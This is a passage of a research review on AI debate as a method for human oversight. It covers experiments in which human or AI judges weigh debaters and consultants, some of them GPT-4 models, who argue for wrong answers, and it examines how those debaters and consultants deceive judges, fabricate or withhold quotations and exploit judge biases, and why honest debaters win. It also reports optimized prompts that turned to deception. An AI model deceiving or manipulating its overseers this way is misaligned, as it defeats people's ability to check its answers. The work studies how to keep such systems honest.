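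Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. The researchers picked out a pair of transcripts to show how. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats. After the opening statements of the debate, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer because they had overlooked the honest debater's evidence about the arms. The honest debater protested, and the judge admitted the mistake. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge moved to 99% for the correct answer.

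The judge who faced a dishonest consultant on the same question heard eleven speeches and demanded the story's opening, its ending and any evidence for the other answer. The consultant supplied a lot of text, including a mention of the Cubans' arrest, but never quoted the line about the planted invoice. The judge ended up assigning a 60% probability to the wrong answer, suspecting that the consultant was hiding something but not knowing what to ask for.

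### What another round was worth

Judges received the same hourly pay whatever they decided, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. With p for the final probability on the correct answer and t for the number of extra rounds, that score was:

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

Leaving aside the charge for rounds, a calibrated judge who is 80% confident can expect a score of:

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

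The same calculation at 90% gives −0.47. Moving from 80% to 90% is therefore worth about 0.25, five times the cost of a round.

A judge can't know in advance that the next round will have this effect, because it may also raise doubts. Suppose the round has a three-in-four chance of raising the judge's confidence from 80% to 90% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 50%. The expected score after the round is −0.60, an improvement of 0.12. That is still more than twice the penalty for another round, so the judge should continue.

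Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 so that judges would continue until they were very sure or had stopped learning anything. Many judges stopped earlier. The researchers suspected that judges were also put off by the time and effort of another round, which the formula left out.

The scores also show how little the judges gained from consultancy. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, yet consultancy judges averaged −1.24 despite being right 74% of the time. The penalty for rounds lowered that average by at most 0.2, so without it they would still have scored no better than −1.04, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Judges beat the score for staying at 50% only in human debate.

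### Who was at fault

Michael and colleagues read the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one for each. Judging by the accuracy figures, 24 debates ended in a wrong verdict, so 8% in the table below means two debates.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | At fault | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | Judge | 38% |
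| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater played on | Judge | 29% |
| Stopped after one round | Judge | 25% |
| Misread the question | Judge | 17% |
| Stopped immediately after changing sides | Judge | 8% |
| Swayed by rhetoric and style | Judge | 8% |
| Failed to present important evidence | Honest debater | 46% |
| Did not respond to the opponent | Honest debater | 21% |

The most common cause, found in 46% of the wrong debates, was that the honest debater didn't use better evidence available in the story. This was not the judge's fault, since a judge who can't see the story can't know what was left out, although a good question might bring it out. The researchers expected stronger debaters to make fewer such mistakes, but conceded that dishonest debaters would improve too.

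Among the judges' own faults, inattention and false intuitions mattered much more than susceptibility to rhetoric. This may be because most of the judges were competitive debaters who knew the rhetorical tricks. It may also reflect how the researchers assigned the labels, since a missed argument is easier to spot in a transcript than the influence of a confident tone, which the judge may not notice either.

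One judge stopped a debate too soon. The question was whether Robert, the narrator of "The Avenger", felt anything about killing a man called Peter or was ruled entirely by cold logic. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek, and the dishonest debater quoted Robert describing himself as a being of logic who doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge gave cold logic a 70% probability and ended the debate, expecting no useful follow-up. In another round, the honest debater could have asked why Robert cried if he had no feelings.

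A third of the debates that judges got wrong ended either after one round or just after the judge had changed sides. The researchers suggested requiring at least one more round in both cases. The proposal is sensible, but the error table covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't be used to estimate how many mistakes the extra round would prevent. Judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates they got right. To measure the risk of stopping early, the researchers would have had to compare accuracy in short and long debates on equally hard questions.

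Most wrong verdicts in consultancy (52%) came when the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful checking sometimes worked, as in a consultancy about the story "Muck Man". The consultant claimed that people agreed to have their bodies altered mainly to gain superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the words on either side of each quotation, until the consultant had to reveal a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working in altered bodies. This supported the other answer, and the judge got the question right, but only after many rounds. The researchers called this outcome atypical.

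### The best judges and the most confident ones

Accuracy varied considerably between judges. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged, while the other 17 were right in about 80% of theirs. Every judge in the top half was at least 90% accurate. The top two belonged to the research team, so they knew the format and its pitfalls unusually well. Their record shows that people can judge such debates very accurately, though some of it may be luck, since they had the best results of 19 judges.

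The judges in the one-turn experiment varied widely too. Those who did well with the story alone also tended to do well when they had arguments (a correlation of 0.43). Judging well in that design may therefore depend partly on skill at searching a text, which doesn't help when the text is hidden.

Hiding the story left many of Michael and colleagues' judges overconfident in their final answers. When judges were less than 90% confident, those in human debates tended to be right more often than they claimed, while those in human consultancies tended to be right less often. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition, whether the debaters and consultants were people or GPT-4.

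Overconfidence also gives judges a reason to stop early. A judge who is 99% confident expects to lose only 0.08 points on average, so even a round that removed all doubt would seem barely worth its 0.05-point penalty. If that judge is really right only 88% of the time, as the most confident judges of human debates were, the true expected loss is 0.81 points, ten times as large. A fair scoring rule can't correct this, because the judge applies it to the wrong probability. Requiring an extra round might, since it doesn't depend on the judge recognizing the overconfidence.

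### GPT-4 as a debater in 2023

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 debated poorly even though it could read the whole story. More than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges scored GPT-4 at 1.6 and human debaters at 2.5 on a five-point scale for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments.

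Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues thought that judges could easily spot its clumsy lies but stayed somewhat suspicious when it was honest. Judges also learned to ask for a summary of the whole plot, and when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer, its summary sometimes gave away the correct one. The researchers suggested that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might have made it worse at lying.

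These results are now mainly of historical interest, because within a few months other researchers had found ways to make AI debaters more persuasive. They still show that having a patient judge who cannot read the story but can ask questions is not enough for debate to beat consultancy. The debaters also have to find good evidence and attack each other's claims.

### Why debate helped in one design and not the other

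Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with two opposing experts than with one who is wrong half the time. Their consultancy judges had no opponent to supply missing evidence, and they ran no condition in which judges received both sides' quotations without the arguments. Judges given only those quotations might have done nearly as well as those who read the debates. If so, both studies would indicate that evidence chosen by opposing sides helps the judge and that the prose around it adds little.

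Access to the story probably mattered as well. A judge who can search the text needs the debaters less, and Michael and colleagues suspected that this led the earlier judges to give the arguments little attention. Their own judges had only the arguments to rely on. Hiding the text makes debate more useful and brings the experiment closer to the situation debate is meant for.

The number of rounds is a weaker explanation. Human debates in the hidden-text experiment averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than the two in the earlier one. The difference in results may come from what debaters expected. A writer who knows no reply is coming can risk a misleading claim in the last speech, but the students on the debate team never knew which speech would be the last. The judge could also ask about anything that remained unclear. Judges don't always need this much control, though. Khan and colleagues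 fixed the number of rounds at three in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges still did well. Carro and colleagues also used three fixed rounds, and their human judges improved without being able to question the debaters.

Experiments with AI judges have had mixed results on whether longer debates improve accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models were trained on feedback from an AI judge, extra turns were more useful when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge that read an answer, a criticism and a rebuttal led to nearly the same final accuracy as training with the normal judge that read only the answer and the criticism. If people are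 similar, an extra round would help most when the judge could not have worked out the answer alone.

The debaters' skill also differed. The earlier writers were freelancers, many with writing experience, and the researchers rated their work above 7 out of 10 on average, but they had little practice at the live argument that debate teams train for. GPT-4's results suggest that debating skill matters, since debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, a weak debater, replaced the humans. But the six-point drop in accuracy from human debate to GPT-4 debate was not statistically significant.

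Practice and feedback are a less convincing explanation. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after every debate and held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong. But in the one-turn experiment, the earlier judges also learned how they had done immediately after each question. Their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The gain was similar with and without arguments, so they seem to have become better at the task in general rather than at judging arguments.

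### Did the judges need more time?

Some judges in the pilot for the one-turn experiment complained that 60 seconds was too short to weigh two arguments about a story they hadn't read, so Parrish and colleagues tried 90 and then 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, judges who had arguments typically answered after 57 seconds. Those who took longer on average were not significantly more accurate.

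In the two-turn experiment, judges had five minutes per decision, and arguments still didn't help, so a shortage of time alone probably didn't cause the earlier result. Time may still matter, because the pilot covered only a narrow range of times and judges in a hurry to earn their next payment may not use the time they have.

In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the time limit restricted how long judges could search the story as well as how long they could think about the arguments. It was meant to keep judges less informed than the debaters, since a judge with an hour could have read the story and ignored the arguments. Michael and colleagues hid the text instead, so they could let judges take as long as they liked. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't separate the effect of time from the effect of access to the text.

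A proper test would hide the story from the judges, give different judges the same finished debates, and randomly assign how long each judge may read. A separate test of early stopping would decide at random whether a judge who wants to end the debate must first read another round. None of the three experiments ran either test.

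## AI debaters made more persuasive, with the text still hidden

GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023, which left open whether better AI debaters would help judges find the truth or just make falsehoods more convincing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested this between November 2023 and January 2024. They again hid QuALITY stories from the judges, but made the debaters more persuasive and used both people and AI models as judges.

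| Condition | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full access to the text | not tested | 92.5% |

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The difference was clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). For the AI judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering blind and reading the story.

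The 28-point gain for human judges is approximate, because the 60% for direct answering comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Khan and colleagues had no human judges read the stories, and assumed such judges would score at least the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers scored on hard questions. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every unhurried reader got right, so judges who read the stories would probably have scored well above 89%, and debate fell further short of that score than the one-point difference suggests.

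### Picking the best of sixteen drafts

Each debate had three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's argument for that round. Their instructions were to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Each argument could have at most 150 words, which limited a debate to 900. Consultants could write up to 300 words per round, for the same total.

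To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several drafts of each argument, 16 in the main experiment and up to 32 in other tests. GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge couldn't see the story, rated each draft against a dummy opponent that only insisted it was right, and the debater used the top-rated draft. The gains levelled off at about 16 drafts. The researchers also had a model that had read the story criticise a draft, which the debater then revised, but this helped less than choosing among drafts. Neither method changed the model itself or used information about which answer was correct.

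### Measuring persuasiveness with Elo ratings

A persuasive debater, in this experiment, is one who wins often whichever answer it has to defend. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying the number of drafts and critiques. In every match the two debaters argued 291 questions, and each took both sides of every question. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the probability that the first one wins is:

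P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Claude 2.1 writing a single draft has a rating of zero by definition. With 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo a rating of −60. The difference is 201 points, so GPT-4-Turbo's chance of winning a debate between them is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 0.76

This rating does not account for whether the debater's answer was correct. To measure the advantage of defending the truth, the researchers gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones, then subtracted the second from the first. The difference was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

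When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled, so only the truth advantage separates them. If that advantage is worth 100 points, the same formula gives the honest copy a 64% chance of winning. At 200 points the chance is 76%, about the AI judge's accuracy in the main experiment. Extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. If it had helped both equally, judge accuracy would not have changed. When the researchers had each debater argue against its own copy on 400 new questions, the AI judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

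Human judges showed a rougher version of the same pattern. In every experiment with GPT-4 models as debaters, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. They did worse with Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts (rated 79) and with GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60), and about equally badly with both despite the 139-point gap. The ratings came from AI judges, and people evidently find somewhat different things persuasive.

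In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out that the relationship between persuasiveness and judge accuracy is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level. The evidence that competent debaters help more than poor ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that accuracy will keep rising with persuasiveness.

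### Why persuasive consultants made the judge worse

In consultancy, the AI judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Choosing among drafts helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at arguing for the truth and bad at arguing against it, so they had more room to improve when defending wrong answers.

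Part of the decline follows from how often the judge agrees with the consultant. Suppose consultants defend 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 90% of them, or 180. At best, the judge accepts all 100 correct answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, so it is right on 120 out of 200, or 60%. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

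Arnesen and colleagues trained their own judge to be less agreeable, and its accuracy did not change noticeably as consultants improved. The fall in accuracy in the earlier experiment was therefore probably due as much to that judge as to consultancy. A tendency to believe whoever is speaking does less harm in a debate, because the judge can't agree with both sides.

### Quotations as a substitute for the story

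The judges couldn't read the story, so Khan and colleagues used software to check the debaters' quotations against it. The software ignored capitals and punctuation, and marked a quotation as verified only if the words matched exactly. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and the rest in yellow. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says such quotations give the judge "some ground truth". Of 16 human judges who answered a survey during the experiments, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding.

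Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by giving GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, three kinds of debate: arguments without verified quotations, quotations without arguments, and both together. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments to them made it less accurate. In Parrish and colleagues' study, arguments had not helped human judges who already had snippets from both sides. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find debates with them more natural to read.

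The AI judge did not use the verification marks until its instructions explained what they meant. In a test on 150 questions, the researchers took finished debates and relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. With the original instructions, this made no difference to the judge's accuracy, whichever side they relabelled. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when they relabelled the dishonest debater's quotations and low when they relabelled the honest debater's. Even with warnings, the AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations.

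A genuine quotation can still mislead the judge until the opponent quotes the next sentence, as in the debate about Osgood's radio. The correct answer can also be hard to demonstrate with quotations, as it was in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. In 14% of those debates, it required a large inference beyond the text.

### Choosing and training the human judges

Khan and colleagues paid 30 fluent English speakers $35 an hour to serve as the human judges. They hired them through Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral and had vetted them for general reasoning skill, so the judges were not a random sample of people. For a week the judges practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and learned the correct answer after each one. The following week they judged 24 hard questions about stories without learning how they had done.

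The researchers then cut the group to 21 judges by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations were of low quality. They chose not to select by accuracy on the hard questions, because debate is meant to supervise AI where nobody has an answer key. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

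This result is useful for picking judges without knowing the answers, but it depends on most judges being right. If a bias misled the majority, selecting for agreement would remove the people who resisted it. The researchers didn't test the rejected judges or an untrained group in the main experiment, so we can't tell how much selection and practice contributed to the 88%. Before the main experiment, the remaining judges had made 2,362 judgments in preliminary experiments, an average of 112 each.

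During training, the judges saw a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many concluded that the best strategy was always to be as confident as possible. The researchers replaced the score with a calibration game, which the judges played for an hour or two. In the main experiment, judges of debates were underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. The answer scale may have contributed to the underconfidence because it stopped at 95%.

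The judges' confidence was still informative. Judgments of finished debates made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident judgments must have been right about 77% of the time.

Khan and colleagues attributed most of the judges' mistakes to the debaters. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and had followed a mistaken intuition in 5%, compared with 29% in Michael and colleagues' debates. In consultancy, 74% of the wrong verdicts came when the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

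Combining six judgments per question, with each vote weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five judges who were each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would be right 98.6% of the time. The actual judges came close to this, perhaps because each read a newly generated debate. An honest debater that chose bad quotations in one debate might choose better ones in another. The researchers could not tell whether voting had corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

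### What the AI judges got wrong

GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate AI judge at every level of debater skill. Co-author Dan Valentine later wrote that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly as a judge and did not clearly help GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weaker judges were worse at telling good debaters from bad ones. In one tournament match, GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave Claude 2.1 the win over a basic version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 86.5% of the questions. Judging the same transcripts, Claude 2.1 gave itself the win on 78.7%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave Claude the win on 70.5%.

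All the AI judges had a position bias, meaning their verdict could change when answers A and B were swapped. The bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining over 98% confident. The researchers therefore had AI judges decide every debate twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. This stops the bias from favouring one side in the statistics, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Human judges showed little position bias in debates, but more when they had to answer without any arguments.

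The AI judges also preferred longer arguments. When the researchers let debaters aim for 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes preferred a long argument to a shorter, more truthful one. Critiques had seemed to improve debaters partly because the revised arguments were longer. A strict word limit, enforced by software that rejected drafts outside it, removed most of this advantage.

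Some attempts to improve the AI judge worked. Taking the majority of three verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo on the same debate raised its accuracy by about four percentage points, and showing it a few example debates with the correct answers raised it by about six. The example debates didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. It improved when the researchers trained it on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates to give only the correct answer, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning as well.

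### Questions from the judge and extra rounds

Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge with a specific doubt should benefit from asking about it. The error analysis suggests one reason. If the main problem is that the honest debater overlooks the best quotation, a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for. AI judges became less accurate when an AI model asked the questions.

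More rounds did not help the AI judges either. The researchers tried up to six rounds and found the highest accuracy after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as the debate went on, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. Longer transcripts seem to hurt judges that have trouble weighing them. In consultancy, extra rounds helped because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing under repeated questioning.

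Nobody tested people with different numbers of rounds. In the survey, seven of the 16 judges thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.

### Was it persuasion that helped?

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The more persuasive debaters generally used more verified quotations, and the strongest chose longer quotations and invented fewer. A judge who rewards genuine quotations gives debaters a reason to find good ones, and in these stories the best evidence usually favours the correct answer. The persuasiveness ratings may therefore have largely measured skill at finding evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which its answer was right.

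Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of evidence and rebuttal more directly on the same kind of task. Their AI judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Debate, in which the two could respond to each other, added only two more percentage points, so most of the gain came from hearing both sides.

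The truth advantage might also come from the debaters' training. Models trained to be honest may argue badly for falsehoods, and in early versions of these debates they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this by choosing wrong answers that were easy to argue for. They also refined their prompts to win more debates rather than to raise judge accuracy, since a debater that always conceded when it was wrong would make the judge perfectly accurate without testing debate. Subtler reluctance could remain, however. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more convincing when they defend what they already believe. If that explains the truth advantage, the advantage might disappear with models willing to deceive.

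Choosing the best of 16 drafts also applies mild optimization pressure. It selects among arguments the debater might have written anyway, so it is unlikely to find a strange tactic that works on one particular judge. Training the debater's weights allows a much wider search.

A later experiment, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), searched more widely without training the debaters. It rewrote their instructions over 20 generations and kept those that won. Instructions with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89. The experiment used a small model and ten questions, and the comparison included deliberately inept strategies, which would strengthen the correlation. In one of the longer runs, instructions to reason carefully were ahead until the last two generations, when instructions to deceive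 overtook them. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that rhetorical style could persuade AI judges to accept false answers when debaters had only one turn and no chance to rebut.

When Khan and colleagues announced their results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader objected that "leads to" in the title suggests a general law and would mislead people who read no further. The reader proposed "led to" instead. Another reader thought the title acceptable but the abstract overstated, because debate had worked on one dataset, with judges who lacked information but not intelligence. Valentine agreed that the abstract needed more caveats. The version in the conference proceedings doesn't mention QuALITY in its abstract, but a later version with the same title does.

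The objection is fair, and the researchers' own earlier attempts support it, since debate hadn't helped when nothing was hidden from the judge. Valentine considered those attempts weak evidence because they came from only a few weeks' work. He proposed that GPT-5, once it existed, should debate before a GPT-4 judge with the same information. If the judge did no better than it did alone on tasks where GPT-5 was much stronger, he would count that against debate. Carro and colleagues later ran an experiment closer to this. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had no privileged access to the answers, and differed from the judge mostly in ability.

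## Judges who already hold a belief, alone and in groups

People who supervise an AI's work on medicine or public policy, unlike the judges of hidden-text debates, will often already have an opinion on the subject, and perhaps on how far to trust the AI. If their opinion on the subject favours the wrong answer, the dishonest debater starts with an advantage.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

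Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They picked 34 judges who shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked each against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Debates and consultancies each lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

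| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges, which the paper's abstract reports as a 15.2% improvement, and 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

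Mainstream judges often gave up a correct answer when the consultant argued for the wrong one. They did so 46 times out of 76, compared with 25 out of 64 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant who disagreed with the judge often met resistance, but in their data judges switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of such sessions. People who trust scientific authority may be more inclined to trust an AI that cites journals, though the experiment didn't test this. Mainstream judges were much less likely to be misled when an opposing debater was present, going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

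Debate corrected firm mistakes less often than tentative ones. Judges who started out wrong with less than 40% confidence changed to the right answer in 61.5% of debates, but those who started out wrong with over 70% confidence did so in only 33.3%. In consultancy, judges with over 70% confidence in a wrong answer corrected it 41.9% of the time, though the difference between debate and consultancy could easily be chance.

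Judges were overconfident under both methods, but less so with debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335, so the consultancy judges did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

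The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any argument, which limits what the experiment can show about false beliefs. Someone who believes masks work may still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The sceptics' views, which most scientists reject, didn't reliably lead them to the wrong verdict on these claims. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

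### Believing the AI before checking it

A judge may have no opinion on the question but still believe that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), at Modulo Research and elsewhere, studied this case in *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

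Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not and 75% for GPT-4 alone. The group with the questions did slightly but significantly worse in the first wave of participants and no differently in the second.

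After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. If anything, the guidance made them worse at this, because guided participants moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones.

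The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The guidance also often misdirected their research. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

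Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That is plausible, but no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. A quick search may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so their confidence in the wrong answer might have risen even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a chatbot beat both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants were more accurate when they exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and most accurate when they exchanged none. They may have answered what they knew and believed the chatbot about the rest, but they may also have talked longest about the hardest questions. Deferring like this works only while the judge knows some things that the AI doesn't.

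Giving judges material for checking an answer isn't enough if they use it to look for agreement. They also need to see the best evidence against the answer, which is the opponent's job to present in a debate. Recchia and colleagues had tried a minimal version of this earlier with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who could also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides made people about as accurate as the model, so it gave them no advantage over simply believing it. The experiment included no rebuttals, so it provides little evidence about longer debates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future experiments show judges the AI's own answer first, since real supervisors will often know or guess it.

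### Beliefs that point to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments so that a false belief about a topic would lead judges towards the wrong answer. They used ten scientific and technological topics, each with ten specific questions. For one question, judges who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft had to choose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. The true account was that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, while the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable.

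The debaters could write up to 100 words per round and did not know what the judge believed. They had to keep their arguments consistent with the general belief behind their answer, so the dishonest debater in this example had to maintain that supersonic passenger travel had never worked. The honest debater could reply that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. This rule kept the two positions from converging, but it probably also made the false answers easier to refute, because a dishonest debater who was free to admit that Concorde existed could have made a more plausible case.

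In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. In the two that compared debate with consultancy, each person judged only one question. The results were:

| Judge's general belief | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall improvement with debate was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Of the 92 debate judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. Of the 80 consultancy judges, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose more with consultancy (16 points) than with debate (10 points).

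Debate judges improved significantly and consultancy judges declined non-significantly, but showing that debate is better requires comparing the two groups directly. Debate judges' final verdicts were 8.9 points ahead, a difference far from significant (p-value of about 0.29), but they had started ten points behind. They gained 16.3 points while consultancy judges lost 2.5, and a test of that 18.8-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.03.

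The second comparison also has a weakness, because a group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct. In the debates, 35% of the judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who started out right switched to the wrong one. At those rates, a group that started at 51.3% accuracy, as the consultancy judges did, would have reached 63.0%. The gain would have been about 12 points instead of 16, and the lead over consultancy about 14 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. Debate therefore probably did better, but neither of these two p-values would remain significant after the kind of correction that Carro and colleagues applied to their own tests.

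The judges' low starting point also affects what the gain means. Before the debate, they did worse than guessing because about half of them held a belief that pointed to the wrong answer. If the debate had only made them drop their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the observed gain. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is also not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18). But if they had all guessed, about 19 of the 38 judges who started out right would have ended up wrong, and only four did. The debates did help judges tell true from false, though those with a false belief still ended up wrong more often than right.

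### Whether the correction spreads

A debate that changes what someone believes about a topic should also help them answer other questions about it. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people who read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question afterwards.

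Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to carry over, because this final accuracy is almost the same as in the main debate experiment. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the uncertainty in the difference between the two experiments ranges from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with either full transfer or none.

Human verdicts were more likely to be right when the judge was confident. Among judges who read a debate and answered the same question, including those who later discussed it with others, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 hardly improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

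### Attention to the opposing side

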